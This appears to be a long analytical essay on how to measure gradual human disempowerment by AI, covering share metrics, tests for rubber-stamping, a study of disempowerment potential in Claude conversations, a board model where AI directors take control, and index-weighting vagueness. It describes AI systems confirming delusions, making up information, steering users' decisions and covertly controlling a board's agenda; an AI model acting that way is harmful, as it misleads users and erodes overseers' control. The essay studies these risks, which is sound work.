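*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that many proposed metrics don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, if everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. Many people would welcome it, because AI would be doing so much valuable work for them.

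Programmers delegated the writing of machine code to compilers decades ago. A compiler is a program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions for the chip, and compilers now produce nearly all the machine code that computers run. By a share metric, people have given up almost all of this work. Few programmers feel that they lost control of their software as a result, because a compiler does what the programmer's text specifies.

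A request such as "add a login page" leaves most of the details for the AI system to decide. Suppose that AI writes every line for two teams. On the first team, the engineers choose how the program stores passwords, know what it will do if a server fails, and could repair it by hand. On the second, they paste error messages into a chatbot until the errors stop. AI's share of the code is 100% on both teams, but only the first team controls its program.

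People can even gain control as the share rises. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research institute RAND, says in its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that his agency has grown with AI in many ways, because he can now build apps and simulations that he never thought he could make. He also lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

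The share is more useful for measuring one kind of influence that Kulveit and his co-authors worry about, which people have because institutions can't run without them. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, a strike by its engineers may stop less work than it once did. But the engineers' bargaining power may not fall steadily as the share rises. If only the engineers can release new versions, a strike stops every release whether AI writes 80% of the code or 95%. They would lose that power if AI took over releases, which might raise the share by less than a percentage point.

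### Signs that people are losing control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes interviewing AI users to help interpret adoption figures. It also suggests three signs that people have lost control: they are less able to predict what a system will do, they say they have lost control, or they approve the system's decisions without really judging them.

Prediction matters because someone can have great power without knowing how to use it. The post's example is an AI that hands somebody a remote control to the universe without telling her what the buttons do. A more ordinary example is the difference between an artist who can realise a particular vision and one who prompts an image generator and picks the result she likes best. A reply to the post adds that a piano greatly extends what a composer can do with her voice, and that software for editing sound waves is less empowering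 even though it can produce any sound.

The benefits office could test this by asking its officials to predict the system's decisions on 100 new claims. If the system grants 80 of them, an official who always answers "granted" scores 80 without understanding the system. So if the officials' average score fell from 95 to 82 over three years, they would have lost most of their ability to predict the system, even if AI's share of claims had stayed at 41%.

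Self-reports are easier to collect but harder to trust, since a minister whose AI systems run smoothly may feel in control even while losing it. Another reply to the post mentions a similar case, the humans in *The Matrix*, who live in a simulation and think it is the late 1990s. So it is worth taking seriously if officials start to say that they can no longer influence a system, but their assurances that all is well are much weaker evidence.

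Approving without judging is often called rubber-stamping. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a fraction *e* of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and an official catches a fraction *c* of the wrong ones. If she never rejects a correct recommendation, her override rate is *e* × *c*. It can fall for opposite reasons:

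| Situation | AI's recommendations that are wrong | Errors she catches | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Later, if the AI has improved | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Later, if she has stopped checking | 10% | 16% | 1.6% |

The forum post's test separates the two later cases. The office plants errors that the official ought to flag and counts how many she catches. Out of 50, she should catch about 40 if she is as careful as before, and about 8 if she has stopped checking.

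A reply to the post agrees that such tests probably catch many failures of oversight, but says they will focus on the ones that people expect and can easily define. It also points out that the tests ignore institutional reasons for failure. An official might flag all 50 planted errors, but her managers might take months to respond to the real ones, or ignore them because admitting them would expose the office to lawsuits. Claimants would then be no better off, even though she passed the test.

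People can also keep their formal role in a decision long after they have lost their power over it. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, asks in an interview with Wilbin how kings with absolute power became figureheads. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, but every act of Parliament still needs it, so the monarch's share would be 100% if we counted laws by who signs them.

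### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure disempowerment directly in *Who's in Charge?* by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

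A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead a person into one of these conditions. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes his understanding of his illness. She could therefore disempower him, but she does so only if she acts against what he considers his best interests.

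The analysis had these steps:

1. A small Claude model screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger Claude model rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment.
3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.
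4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or a related risk factor, such as a vulnerable user. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" is within one level of every level except "severe".

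Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked on the study, published these approximate rates:

| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

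Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. They also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The first figure is about one in ten of the conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, and the second is about one in fifty of those with at least moderate potential for distorted actions. The true rates are probably higher, because a user who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

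The most important result for the objection is that disempowerment potential varied widely by subject. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, a much less common subject. A rise in AI's share of code would therefore be very weak evidence about disempowerment of this kind. If people started using Claude for more coding and changed nothing else, the overall rate of disempowerment potential would fall, even though just as many people were relying on its judgment about whether to leave their partners.

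Measuring how people delegate, as well as how much, does not solve this problem. In its Economic Index, which tracks the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as "directive" if the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The share of such conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August and fell to 32% in November. The fall does not show that people took back some control in the autumn, because someone who tells Claude to correct the spelling in a letter has a directive conversation and gives up nothing that matters. Many of the worrying conversations in *Who's in Charge?* went on for dozens or hundreds of exchanges, with users repeatedly asking what to do. The index could well count these as "augmentation", its category for conversations in which people learn, get feedback or work through a task with Claude.

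Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. It also rose within the subjects where it was most common, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. But the people who give feedback may have changed, and so may their reasons. For example, if 5 in every 100 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 50 are complaints about simple mistakes, then halving the complaints with better models leaves 5 in 75. The rate rises from 5% to 6.7%, although the number of conversations with disempowerment potential hasn't changed.

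User ratings support the doubts about self-reports. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Approval was below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

The study has two limits that matter for gradual disempowerment. It covers single conversations on one company's consumer service, so it can't show how a person changes over months, or what happens in firms and ministries. And its definition of disempowerment concerns what happens to a person within her circumstances, whatever those are. Under this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values. The definition also leaves out most loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate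 by the stars but have GPS. The last clerk who can process a claim by hand could retire without anyone having a false belief or acting against their values, so the study's method would detect nothing. It also wouldn't detect a minister's loss of power if she fully understood that she had lost it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe is more structural, and could occur with or without much disempowerment of individuals.

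### A board that replaces its members

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, instead use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to look at the structure of decision-making. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members, if they agree, settle the outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any member left. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

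Take a company board with five directors that decides by majority vote. Any three directors are a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Now suppose that the company replaces the directors with AI systems, one at a time. When there are *k* AI directors, the number of minimal coalitions made up only of people is the number of ways to choose three from the remaining 5 − *k*. The full results are:

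| AI directors | AI's share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement raises AI's share of the seats by the same 20 percentage points, but only the third transfers control. With two AI directors, the three people can still settle any question if they agree, but with three, the AI systems can do so if they agree, and the two remaining people can't stop them.

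In the model, the change shows up only when we ask whether any coalition of people can still win without AI. The minimal coalitions always have three members. On average, AI fills 20% of their places after one replacement, 40% after two, and so on, which is the same as its share of the seats.

The example also assumes that AI directors disagree with each other as often as people do. If they are copies of one model and always vote alike, they gain influence sooner. Two such directors lose a vote only if all three people oppose them. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, that happens one time in eight, so the AI is on the winning side 88% of the time with 40% of the seats. A single director on the all-human board is on the winning side 69% of the time.

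The voting rule matters too. If the board needs four votes out of five to act, people can no longer pass anything without AI after the second replacement, when only three of them are left. But two people can still block any proposal, so AI can't pass anything without people until the fourth replacement. In between, people can prevent changes but can't make them on their own, and it isn't obvious whether they are still in control.

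Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state for the erosion of agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The majority-rule board would reach it at the third replacement if the AI directors always voted as one. But this structure alone does not show that people have lost control. A committee of five people that must be unanimous has the same structure, because its only minimal decisive coalition is all five members. To tell this committee from a board that AI has captured, we need to know who is in the coalition.

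### Power without a vote

Replacing a human director with an AI system combines two of the three pathways by which, according to Moon and Boudreaux, AI reduces human agency. These are human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have a part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. AI enfranchisement can happen without anybody leaving the board. If the company keeps all five people and adds AI directors, the people can outvote up to four of them by voting together. When it adds a fifth, a majority is six out of ten, and the people can no longer pass anything by themselves. When it adds a sixth, the AI systems can pass any motion without a human vote.

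The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that people choose from. Suppose that the board is all human again and must choose a city for a new factory. The directors rank the cities like this:

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directors | Lyon | Turin | Porto |
| Two others | Turin | Porto | Lyon |
| The fifth | Porto | Lyon | Turin |

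When a board of five directors compares three cities in pairs, Lyon beats Turin by three votes to two, Turin beats Porto by four to one, and Porto beats Lyon by three to two. An AI assistant without a vote chooses which two cities the board compares first, and the winner is then compared with the third. If the assistant starts with Lyon and Turin, Lyon wins and then loses to Porto. If it starts with Turin and Porto, Turin wins and then loses to Lyon. If it starts with Lyon and Porto, Porto wins and then loses to Turin. As long as the directors vote for the city they prefer each time, the assistant can get any result by leaving the city it wants until last.

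Few boards have circular preferences like this, but an assistant can also leave options out. If it cuts 40 possible cities to three, the board may never hear of the one most directors would have chosen. Boudreaux calls this practically invisible, because people don't know which options AI has excluded. AI still has 0% of the votes, and counting coalitions among the directors would still give ten made up only of people.

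The model can deal with this if whoever applies it takes the assistant into account. Three directors who agree are decisive between Lyon and Porto, but not for a city that isn't on the list, unless they can add it. If an option can reach the board only through the assistant, then every coalition that could bring it about includes the assistant. An auditor who counted only the people in the boardroom would miss this, as would one who looked at the retailer's ten job offers, all of which a recruiter made, and overlooked the software that had already rejected 600 applicants.

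To find out how much the assistant's selection matters, the company could occasionally show the directors some of the cities the assistant had dropped. If they regularly preferred one of these to every city on the shortlist, the assistant would be affecting their decisions a great deal. If they rarely did, it would mainly be saving them time.

### Measurable, but easy to accept

Moon and Boudreaux come closest to stating the objection when they claim that the erosion of human agency is "measurable across domains". They also warn that the danger of gradual disempowerment is "that no single change appears catastrophic". The board shows how both can be true. If the company's secretary counted the all-human coalitions as the replacements went on, she would write down 10, 4, 1 and 0. The count falls by 6, then 3, then 1, so the replacement that ends people's control changes it the least, and on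 a graph the decline would seem to be levelling off.

The secretary still knows more than someone who knows only AI's share of the seats, because a zero in the secretary's figures means that people can't settle anything without AI. On this board the tolerance premise is false at a step that anyone can identify in advance, which is the sort of evidence the objector needs.

But the board has written rules, and most delegation happens where the rules are unwritten. If an official nearly always confirms a system's recommendations, someone would have to test whether she catches planted errors before knowing whether to count her in a decisive coalition. Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics for the erosion exist, and Boudreaux said in June 2026 that he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to assess how AI models affect human decision-making. Their claim that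 erosion is measurable therefore rests on a model that could be applied widely, and the objector can cite a published series of measurements for code but not yet for erosion.

Besides minimum levels of human participation, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. This ability can matter more than AI's current share of the seats on a board. Suppose one company's board consists entirely of AI systems, but its human shareholders can dismiss them at the next annual meeting and know people who could take over. Another company has three AI directors out of five, and the board fills its own vacancies. AI has a larger share of the seats at the first company, but only that company's shareholders can still put people back in charge.

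## Does choosing a metric remove the sorites or move it?

Suppose that a parliament grows tired of debating whether people are still in control and passes a law to define the phrase: people have lost control once AI makes over 50% of decisions. Philosophers call a sharp definition that takes the place of a vague word a precisification. The law seems to give the objector what she wants, because anyone with the figures can now name the step that ended human control. People could take three views of it:

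1. Removal: The law leaves no sorites, just as a legal age of majority leaves no puzzle about which birthday makes someone an adult.
2. Relocation: The vagueness returns in the choices that produce the metric, namely the attribution rule, the weights for different activities and the cut-off.
3. Arbitrariness: The available metrics are few and very different. Choosing one may be arbitrary, but no chain of small steps leads from one to the next.

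### A line drawn by law

Williamson (2016) remarks that the heap would pose no problem if we defined precisely how many grains make one. He imagines a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. If a bylaw set the minimum at 10,000 grains, the council would only have to count them.

Parliament's law works the same way. Under it, the tolerance premise (one more step of delegation never makes the difference between keeping and losing control) is false at a step anyone can identify. The line can be useful without being in the best place. A voting age of 18 saves a country from having to judge each teenager's maturity, and 17 or 19 would do that equally well.

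But a definition can also change what a word means. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word, "nice". A number is nice if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Someone who makes the word precise has to settle those three numbers and leave the others as they are. For Fine, this extends the word's meaning without changing it.

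An age of majority more or less passes this test as a definition of adulthood, since toddlers are still children under it and forty-year-olds are adults. The 50% law fails, because under it engineers who let AI write every line have lost control of their program even if they could repair it by hand.

Parliament could make an exception for work that people are able to take back, but it would then have to define "able to take back". Shareholders clearly can if they could replace an all-AI board within a week, and clearly can't if they would need twenty years to train successors. Between those cases, one more day of delay never seems to make the difference, so the exception has its own sorites.

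### How long is a real review?

The attribution rule has the same problem. The retailer's manager confirms each of the software's rejections after four seconds. If that isn't a real review and ten minutes is, the law needs a minimum somewhere in between, and nobody believes that a manager who takes 30 seconds exercises judgement while one who takes 29 does not.

Parliament can set the minimum at 30 seconds by decree, but anyone who wants it at 60 will argue about when a manager is really judging an application. That is a small version of the question about control that the law was supposed to settle. Everett describes a similar dispute in *Vague Disagreements and the Sorites Paradox*, where two people who argue over whether a man of seventy is an "old man" seem to appeal neither to their own separate standards nor to a common standard that the language has already fixed.

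Still, a shared threshold is worth having even if it is arbitrary, as Morreau shows in *Grading in Groups*, a paper on juries, committees and expert panels. In his example, two teachers grade two tests. Mr. Easy gives a B for 60%, while Ms. Measly wants at least 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%. The results are:

| Student | Mr. Easy's test | Ms. Measly's test | Total of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
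| Jack | 63%, a B | 88%, a B | 151 |
| Jill | 89%, a B | 64%, a D | 153 |

Anyone who sees only the grades will prefer Jack, though Jill scored slightly higher overall. Morreau proves that when we know nothing about the graders' thresholds, grades carry no more information than rankings, and that under some plausible conditions no rule for combining them reliably reflects what the graders collectively think. If we know that all the graders share the same thresholds, combining grades can be reliable.

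Companies that rate who led a task are grading too. Suppose raters at one company say AI led only if a person just approved the result, while raters at another say so even if the person corrected the work twice. The second company could publish a higher share of AI-led tasks while delegating less. If both had to use the same rule, their shares would at least be comparable, wherever the rule drew the line.

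Morreau thinks that people can settle thresholds by decree only when they are grading one thing. The National Rifle Association grades American politicians on their support for its positions, and it could specify what proportion of votes earns an A. A restaurant's grade depends on ingredients, technique, ambience and value for money, which diners weigh differently. Unless people settle the weights in advance, Morreau argues, it can't be completely clear what the grades measure. The threshold "over 50% of decisions" is more like a restaurant's grade, because it combines different kinds of decisions, including trades, hires and lines of code.

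### Three activities, one number

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) examines indices that combine several measures of a country's progress into one number. Some are based on theory. Gross domestic product, for example, weights cars and haircuts by their prices, and economists can explain when prices are good weights. Ravallion calls an index a "mashup" when its producer can choose what to include and how much each part counts, limited only by the available data.

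An index of delegation to AI would be a mashup, because there are no market prices for human control. The figures in this example are invented. They give AI's share, in per cent, of three activities in one country over five years, and then the index under three sets of weights. The weights for code, trades and hiring add up to 100, and the index is

I = (*w*₁ × code + *w*₂ × trades + *w*₃ × hiring) / 100

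| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Trades | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 |
| Hiring | 5 | 10 | 18 | 28 | 40 |
| Index, equal weights | 31.7 | 40.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 62.7 |
| Index, weights 50/25/25 | 33.8 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Index, weights 20/20/60 | 21.0 | 28.4 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 53.6 |

The country passes 50% in year 4 with equal weights, in year 3 if code counts for half, and in year 5 if hiring counts for 60%. With equal weights, a cut-off of 48% instead of 50% would put the loss of control in year 3, and a cut-off of 57% would put it in year 5.

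Ravallion calls the equal weights in the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking that combines health, education and income, "an arbitrary judgment", though equal weights may look neutral. He notes that the weights had not changed in twenty years of public debate. Wydick (2026), in a guide to building indices, also finds that researchers often follow convention and precedent.

Weights also commit people to trade-offs that they may not notice. Under the 20/20/60 weights, handing over one more percentage point of hiring decisions counts as much as handing over three more points of code, and few people have a view on whether that is right. Similarly, Ravallion calculated that the 2010 version of the Human Development Index implicitly valued an extra year of life at about $0.50 a year in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries, and he doubts that its designers meant this.

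The choice of weights can matter even when different weights give similar results. Ravallion compared two versions of a World Bank index that rates poor countries' policies, one of which gives extra weight to governance. Across countries, the two versions have a correlation of 0.96. But the Bank uses the index to allocate cheap loans, and small differences in the index change the loans a lot. He estimated that the extra weight on governance raised loans by at least 20% for 16 of the 77 countries and cut them by at least 20% for another 15. A 50% law would be even more sensitive near its cut-off, because a tenth of a point could determine whether a country counts as having lost control.

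### One point at a time

Now suppose that a committee starts with the weights 20/20/60, leaves trades at 20, and moves one point at a time from hiring to code. A single move never changes the index by more than 0.6 points in any year. These are the results:

| Weight on code | Weight on hiring | First year over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 80 to 68 | None of the five |
| 13 to 28 | 67 to 52 | Year 5 |
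| 29 to 43 | 51 to 37 | Year 4 |
| 44 to 63 | 36 to 17 | Year 3 |
| 64 to 80 | 16 to 0 | Year 2 |

The committee can defend each change to the weights by pointing out that nobody can tell whether code deserves 28 or 29. That one-point change brings the loss of control forward from year 5 to year 4. The effect looks like a full year only because the committee reads the index once a year. If the shares rose steadily between readings, the change would make the index pass the 50% mark less than four weeks sooner.

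The sorites is back, with "reasonable weighting" as the vague phrase:

1. The weights 20/20/60 are reasonable.
2. If a set of weights is reasonable, it is still reasonable after one point moves from hiring to code.
3. So the weights 80/20/0 are reasonable, although they leave hiring out altogether.

A defender of removal can reasonably reply that every legal line has a history of this kind. Legislators could have argued from 18 years to 18 years and a day, and so on up to 40, but they picked a number, and the argument stopped mattering. They face the vague question once, when they write the law, whereas a society without a line faces it at each step of delegation. The practical version of the argument, in which each step brings a benefit, doesn't obviously apply either, because nobody gains an hour's work or an edge over a rival by moving a weight from 28 to 29.

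The reply works as long as the line stays fixed. Laws can safely use age because the length of a year doesn't change. Metrics for AI go out of date, and the people who maintain them have good reasons to revise them, as the Census Bureau did when it changed its question about AI twice within a year. Once revision is normal, a small change to a metric's weights can be very useful to some people, such as a government that would otherwise have to announce that its people have lost control.

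Suppose the country begins with equal weights and its index is 49.0 in year 3. The committee then moves one point of weight from code to hiring every four weeks, or 13 points a year, perhaps because hiring has become a bigger public concern. The index is 48.9 in year 4 and 49.7 in year 5, so it never passes 50%, even though AI's share of all three activities has risen every year. Each adjustment lowers the index by only about half a point, but after two years the weight on code has fallen from 33 to 7.

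### Metrics with nothing in between

Someone who takes the third view could say that this trouble comes from using an index at all. Most people who choose a metric do not reach it by small steps. GitHub counts pull requests and Anthropic counts lines, and there is no unit halfway between them. Anthropic's three cut-offs for its research work gave 0%, 26% and over 90% for the same month, and the differences between these results are far too large to call negligible.

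On this view, a choice can be arbitrary without being vague. Fine mentions a similar case, the straw that breaks the camel's back. The puzzle there is not about vagueness, though it may seem arbitrary that one particular straw does it. Arbitrary choices need not be foolish either. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, starts from Thomas Kuhn's observation that scientists may weigh the criteria for a good theory differently and so rationally make different choices.

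In the invented country, people who look only at code or only at trades will say that AI's share passed 50% in year 2. Those who look only at hiring will say it hasn't yet. They disagree because they care about different activities, so agreeing on how to treat borderline cases wouldn't settle the disagreement.

So the third view is right about many choices of metric, but not when people compromise. An index that counts only code and one that counts only hiring are about as different as two metrics can be. If a committee settles a disagreement between them by averaging, it creates a chain of small steps that wasn't there before, because 99 other indexes lie between the two, each one percentage point of weight from the next.

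Choosing between metrics can also involve small steps. Morreau describes two restaurants, one with a better menu and the other with a nicer view. Neither seems better overall, yet they don't seem equally good, because adding one special to the first menu wouldn't make that restaurant better overall. Presumably a second or third special wouldn't either, but enough of them plainly would. Suppose a ministry must choose between a precise count of AI's decisions and a rough test of whether its staff can overrule the system. No single slight improvement to the count seems to decide the choice, but if the count came to include every decision and who could reverse it, the ministry would surely choose it.

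Some linguists think vagueness comes from combining many judgements into one, as Grinsell (2015) argues in *An argument for vagueness with holes*. Even whether something is a heap depends on at least its height and width, and results from social choice theory limit how well such judgements can combine. *Avoiding predicate whiplash* adds that a small change in one criterion can cause a big change in the combined result, and that vagueness comes from avoiding this. If so, the vagueness of "in control" protects people from seeing a country's status change because the weight of code went from 28 to 29, and a metric with a cut-off removes that protection.

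### What holds on every reasonable metric

If no single metric is the right one, people can still look for claims that hold on all the reasonable ones. In Fine's theory, supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

Suppose that people in the invented country agree on the cut-off of 50% and on the three activities, and agree that each activity deserves a weight of at least 20. They can then calculate the lowest and highest possible index for each year:

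| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest index | 21.0 | 28.4 | 36.6 | 45.0 | 53.6 |
| Highest index | 39.0 | 48.4 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
| Over 50%? | No | No | Depends | Depends | Yes |

They can assert that the country had not passed 50% by year 2 and that it had by year 5. They should not assert either for years 3 and 4.

Fine's theory also explains what is wrong with the sorites. On every admissible weighting there is some year in which the index first passes 50%, so it is true that there was such a year, and the tolerance premise is false. But the year varies with the weighting, so no particular year can be named. Fine thinks people find the tolerance premise tempting partly because they confuse "there is a step that makes the difference" with "there is a particular step that we can point to". The objector needs the second claim, but supervaluationism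 supports only the first.

The theory does rule out what the committee did to keep its index below 50%. Fine gives the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. We can make the words precise so that the blob is pink, or so that it is red, but never both. In the same way, the committee may choose any admissible weights, but it has to apply them to all five years. With any fixed weights the index rises every year, because all three shares do. No single weighting could produce the committee's flat series of 49.0, 48.9 and 49.7, and its critics can point this out without agreeing on the right weights.

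The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar position from the study of collective choice. In *The importance of incompleteness*, he explores why theories of choice should allow partial orderings, which are rankings that don't cover every pair of options. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, follow him in proposing that partial orderings can lead to practical solutions where people don't fully agree, for example on environmental policy or pandemic response. Barrett and Salles note that the philosopher John Broome had already considered vagueness and incompleteness together in 1997.

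Suppose a neighbouring country has delegated 60% of code, 54% of trades and 28% of hiring. It has delegated at least as much of every activity as the first country had in year 2, and more of two, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Compared with the first country in year 3, it has delegated less code and more hiring. Its index is lower with the weights 50/25/25 (50.5 against 55.5) and higher with 20/20/60 (39.6 against 36.6). Someone who accepts partial orderings will leave the neighbour and the first country in year 3 unranked.

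To make such comparisons possible, statisticians would have to publish the three shares separately, which Ravallion calls the "dashboard" alternative to a single index. He also praises websites that let readers set the weights and watch the ranking change. Publishing several cut-offs also helps, because one cut-off can show a change that another misses, as Anthropic's did. Morreau similarly argues in *Supergrading* that graders with different standards can together tell more items apart.

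### Which metrics are reasonable?

Everything in the last table depends on the agreement that each activity deserves a weight of at least 20. Seth and McGillivray (2018) use a method of this kind in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, and assume that people have already agreed on the smallest and largest weights to allow. When Seth and McGillivray tested the Human Development Index, they found that more than two-thirds of countries' improvements between 1980 and 2013 did not hold up under the alternative weights.

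People in the invented country could easily disagree about the minimum. This is how the results change with it:

| Smallest weight allowed | Not over 50% on any weighting | Depends on the weighting | Over 50% on every weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Years 1 to 3 | None | Years 4 and 5 |
| 26 | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 | Years 4 and 5 |
| 20 | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 and 4 | Year 5 |
| 17 | Year 1 | Years 2 to 4 | Year 5 |
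| 14 | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | None |

Nobody can say why 15 would be a reasonable minimum and 14 wouldn't. But with a minimum of 15, everyone can assert that the country had passed 50% by year 5, and with 14 they can't. People can use supervaluationism to decide what to assert once they know which metrics are reasonable, but "reasonable" is as vague as "in control".

Fine saw this difficulty in his own theory. He allows that it may be vague which ways of making a word precise are admissible, and that this vagueness may go on without end, since no level seems a natural place to stop. When people look at a vague word, he writes, they see "blurred boundaries, not clear boundaries to boundaries". In later work, he proposes an alternative to supervaluationism. On this view, vagueness concerns how a word relates to a whole range of cases rather than to a single one.

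His 1975 paper does suggest a way to stop the regress, by treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. Applied to metrics, this means that if people seriously disagree about whether a weighting is reasonable, they should count it as reasonable. This policy is cautious, but the more metrics people accept, the less they can assert. If they accept every possible weighting of the three activities, they can still say that the country had not passed 50% in year 1 and that delegation has risen every year. Most people who worry about gradual disempowerment believed that delegation was rising every year before anyone had collected figures.

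If some reasonable metrics don't measure shares, the country may not even be able to say that people have less control than they had. Suppose that officials in year 5 catch as many planted errors as they did in year 1. Control hasn't changed if it is measured by how well people check AI, but it has fallen every year if it is measured by shares.

Supervaluationism is about what people may assert, so a government must still choose what to do while the metrics disagree. If it waits until it can assert that the country has passed 50%, it will act only when the last reasonable metric agrees. With a minimum weight of 20, that happens in year 5, when AI makes 40% of hiring decisions. A government that acts as soon as any reasonable metric passes 50% will act in year 3, when AI makes 18% of them. It will sometimes act too early, and whether that is worse than acting too late depends mostly on how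 hard it would be to take the decisions back from AI.

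## Do people stop when they can see the numbers?

A government that has chosen a metric and a cut-off still has to act when the metric reaches the cut-off. Those who raise the practical form of the objection assume that it will, because people who can see a step can halt it. But those who fear gradual disempowerment expect people to decide each time that they would lose too much by refusing. We can check this disagreement about behaviour against other slow changes that people have measured.

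### Sixty-eight years of readings

Climate change is the best-documented case. On 29 March 1958 Charles David Keeling measured 313 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. In May 2026 the level there reached 432.00 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). NOAA, a US government agency that has kept a separate record since 1974, measured 432.3 ppm for the same month. Both records show a rise of 1.8 ppm since May 2025.

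No share metric for AI is nearly as good as the carbon dioxide record. Two independent teams agree on the size of a single year's step, and a molecule of carbon dioxide counts the same whoever emitted it, so there is no attribution rule to argue about. When lava from Mauna Loa buried the access road in 2022, scientists set up instruments on a neighbouring volcano to keep the series going. Keeling recognised early on that the carbon dioxide level rose every year, and it is still rising.

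We don't know how high the level would be if nobody had measured it. The record may have slowed emissions, and governments could hardly have negotiated about a rise they hadn't noticed. But the record also shows that people can have an excellent measurement of a rise for decades without stopping it.

### How unusual weather becomes normal

Few people follow the carbon dioxide record, but everybody experiences the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied how long Americans keep finding unusual temperatures worth mentioning. Using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016, they compared each county's weekly temperature with its average for the same week in the 1980s and counted the posts about the weather, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter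 users.

People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold. But the extra posts disappeared in counties where the same unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row. Comments on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though those estimates are less precise. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

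People had stopped remarking on the unusual temperatures, but they hadn't adapted to them. The researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual heat and cold still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

Moore and colleagues turned this into a model of what people expect. If T(*y*) is the temperature in year *y*, the expected temperature is

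B(*y*) = *w*₂T(*y* − 2) + *w*₃T(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈T(*y* − 8)

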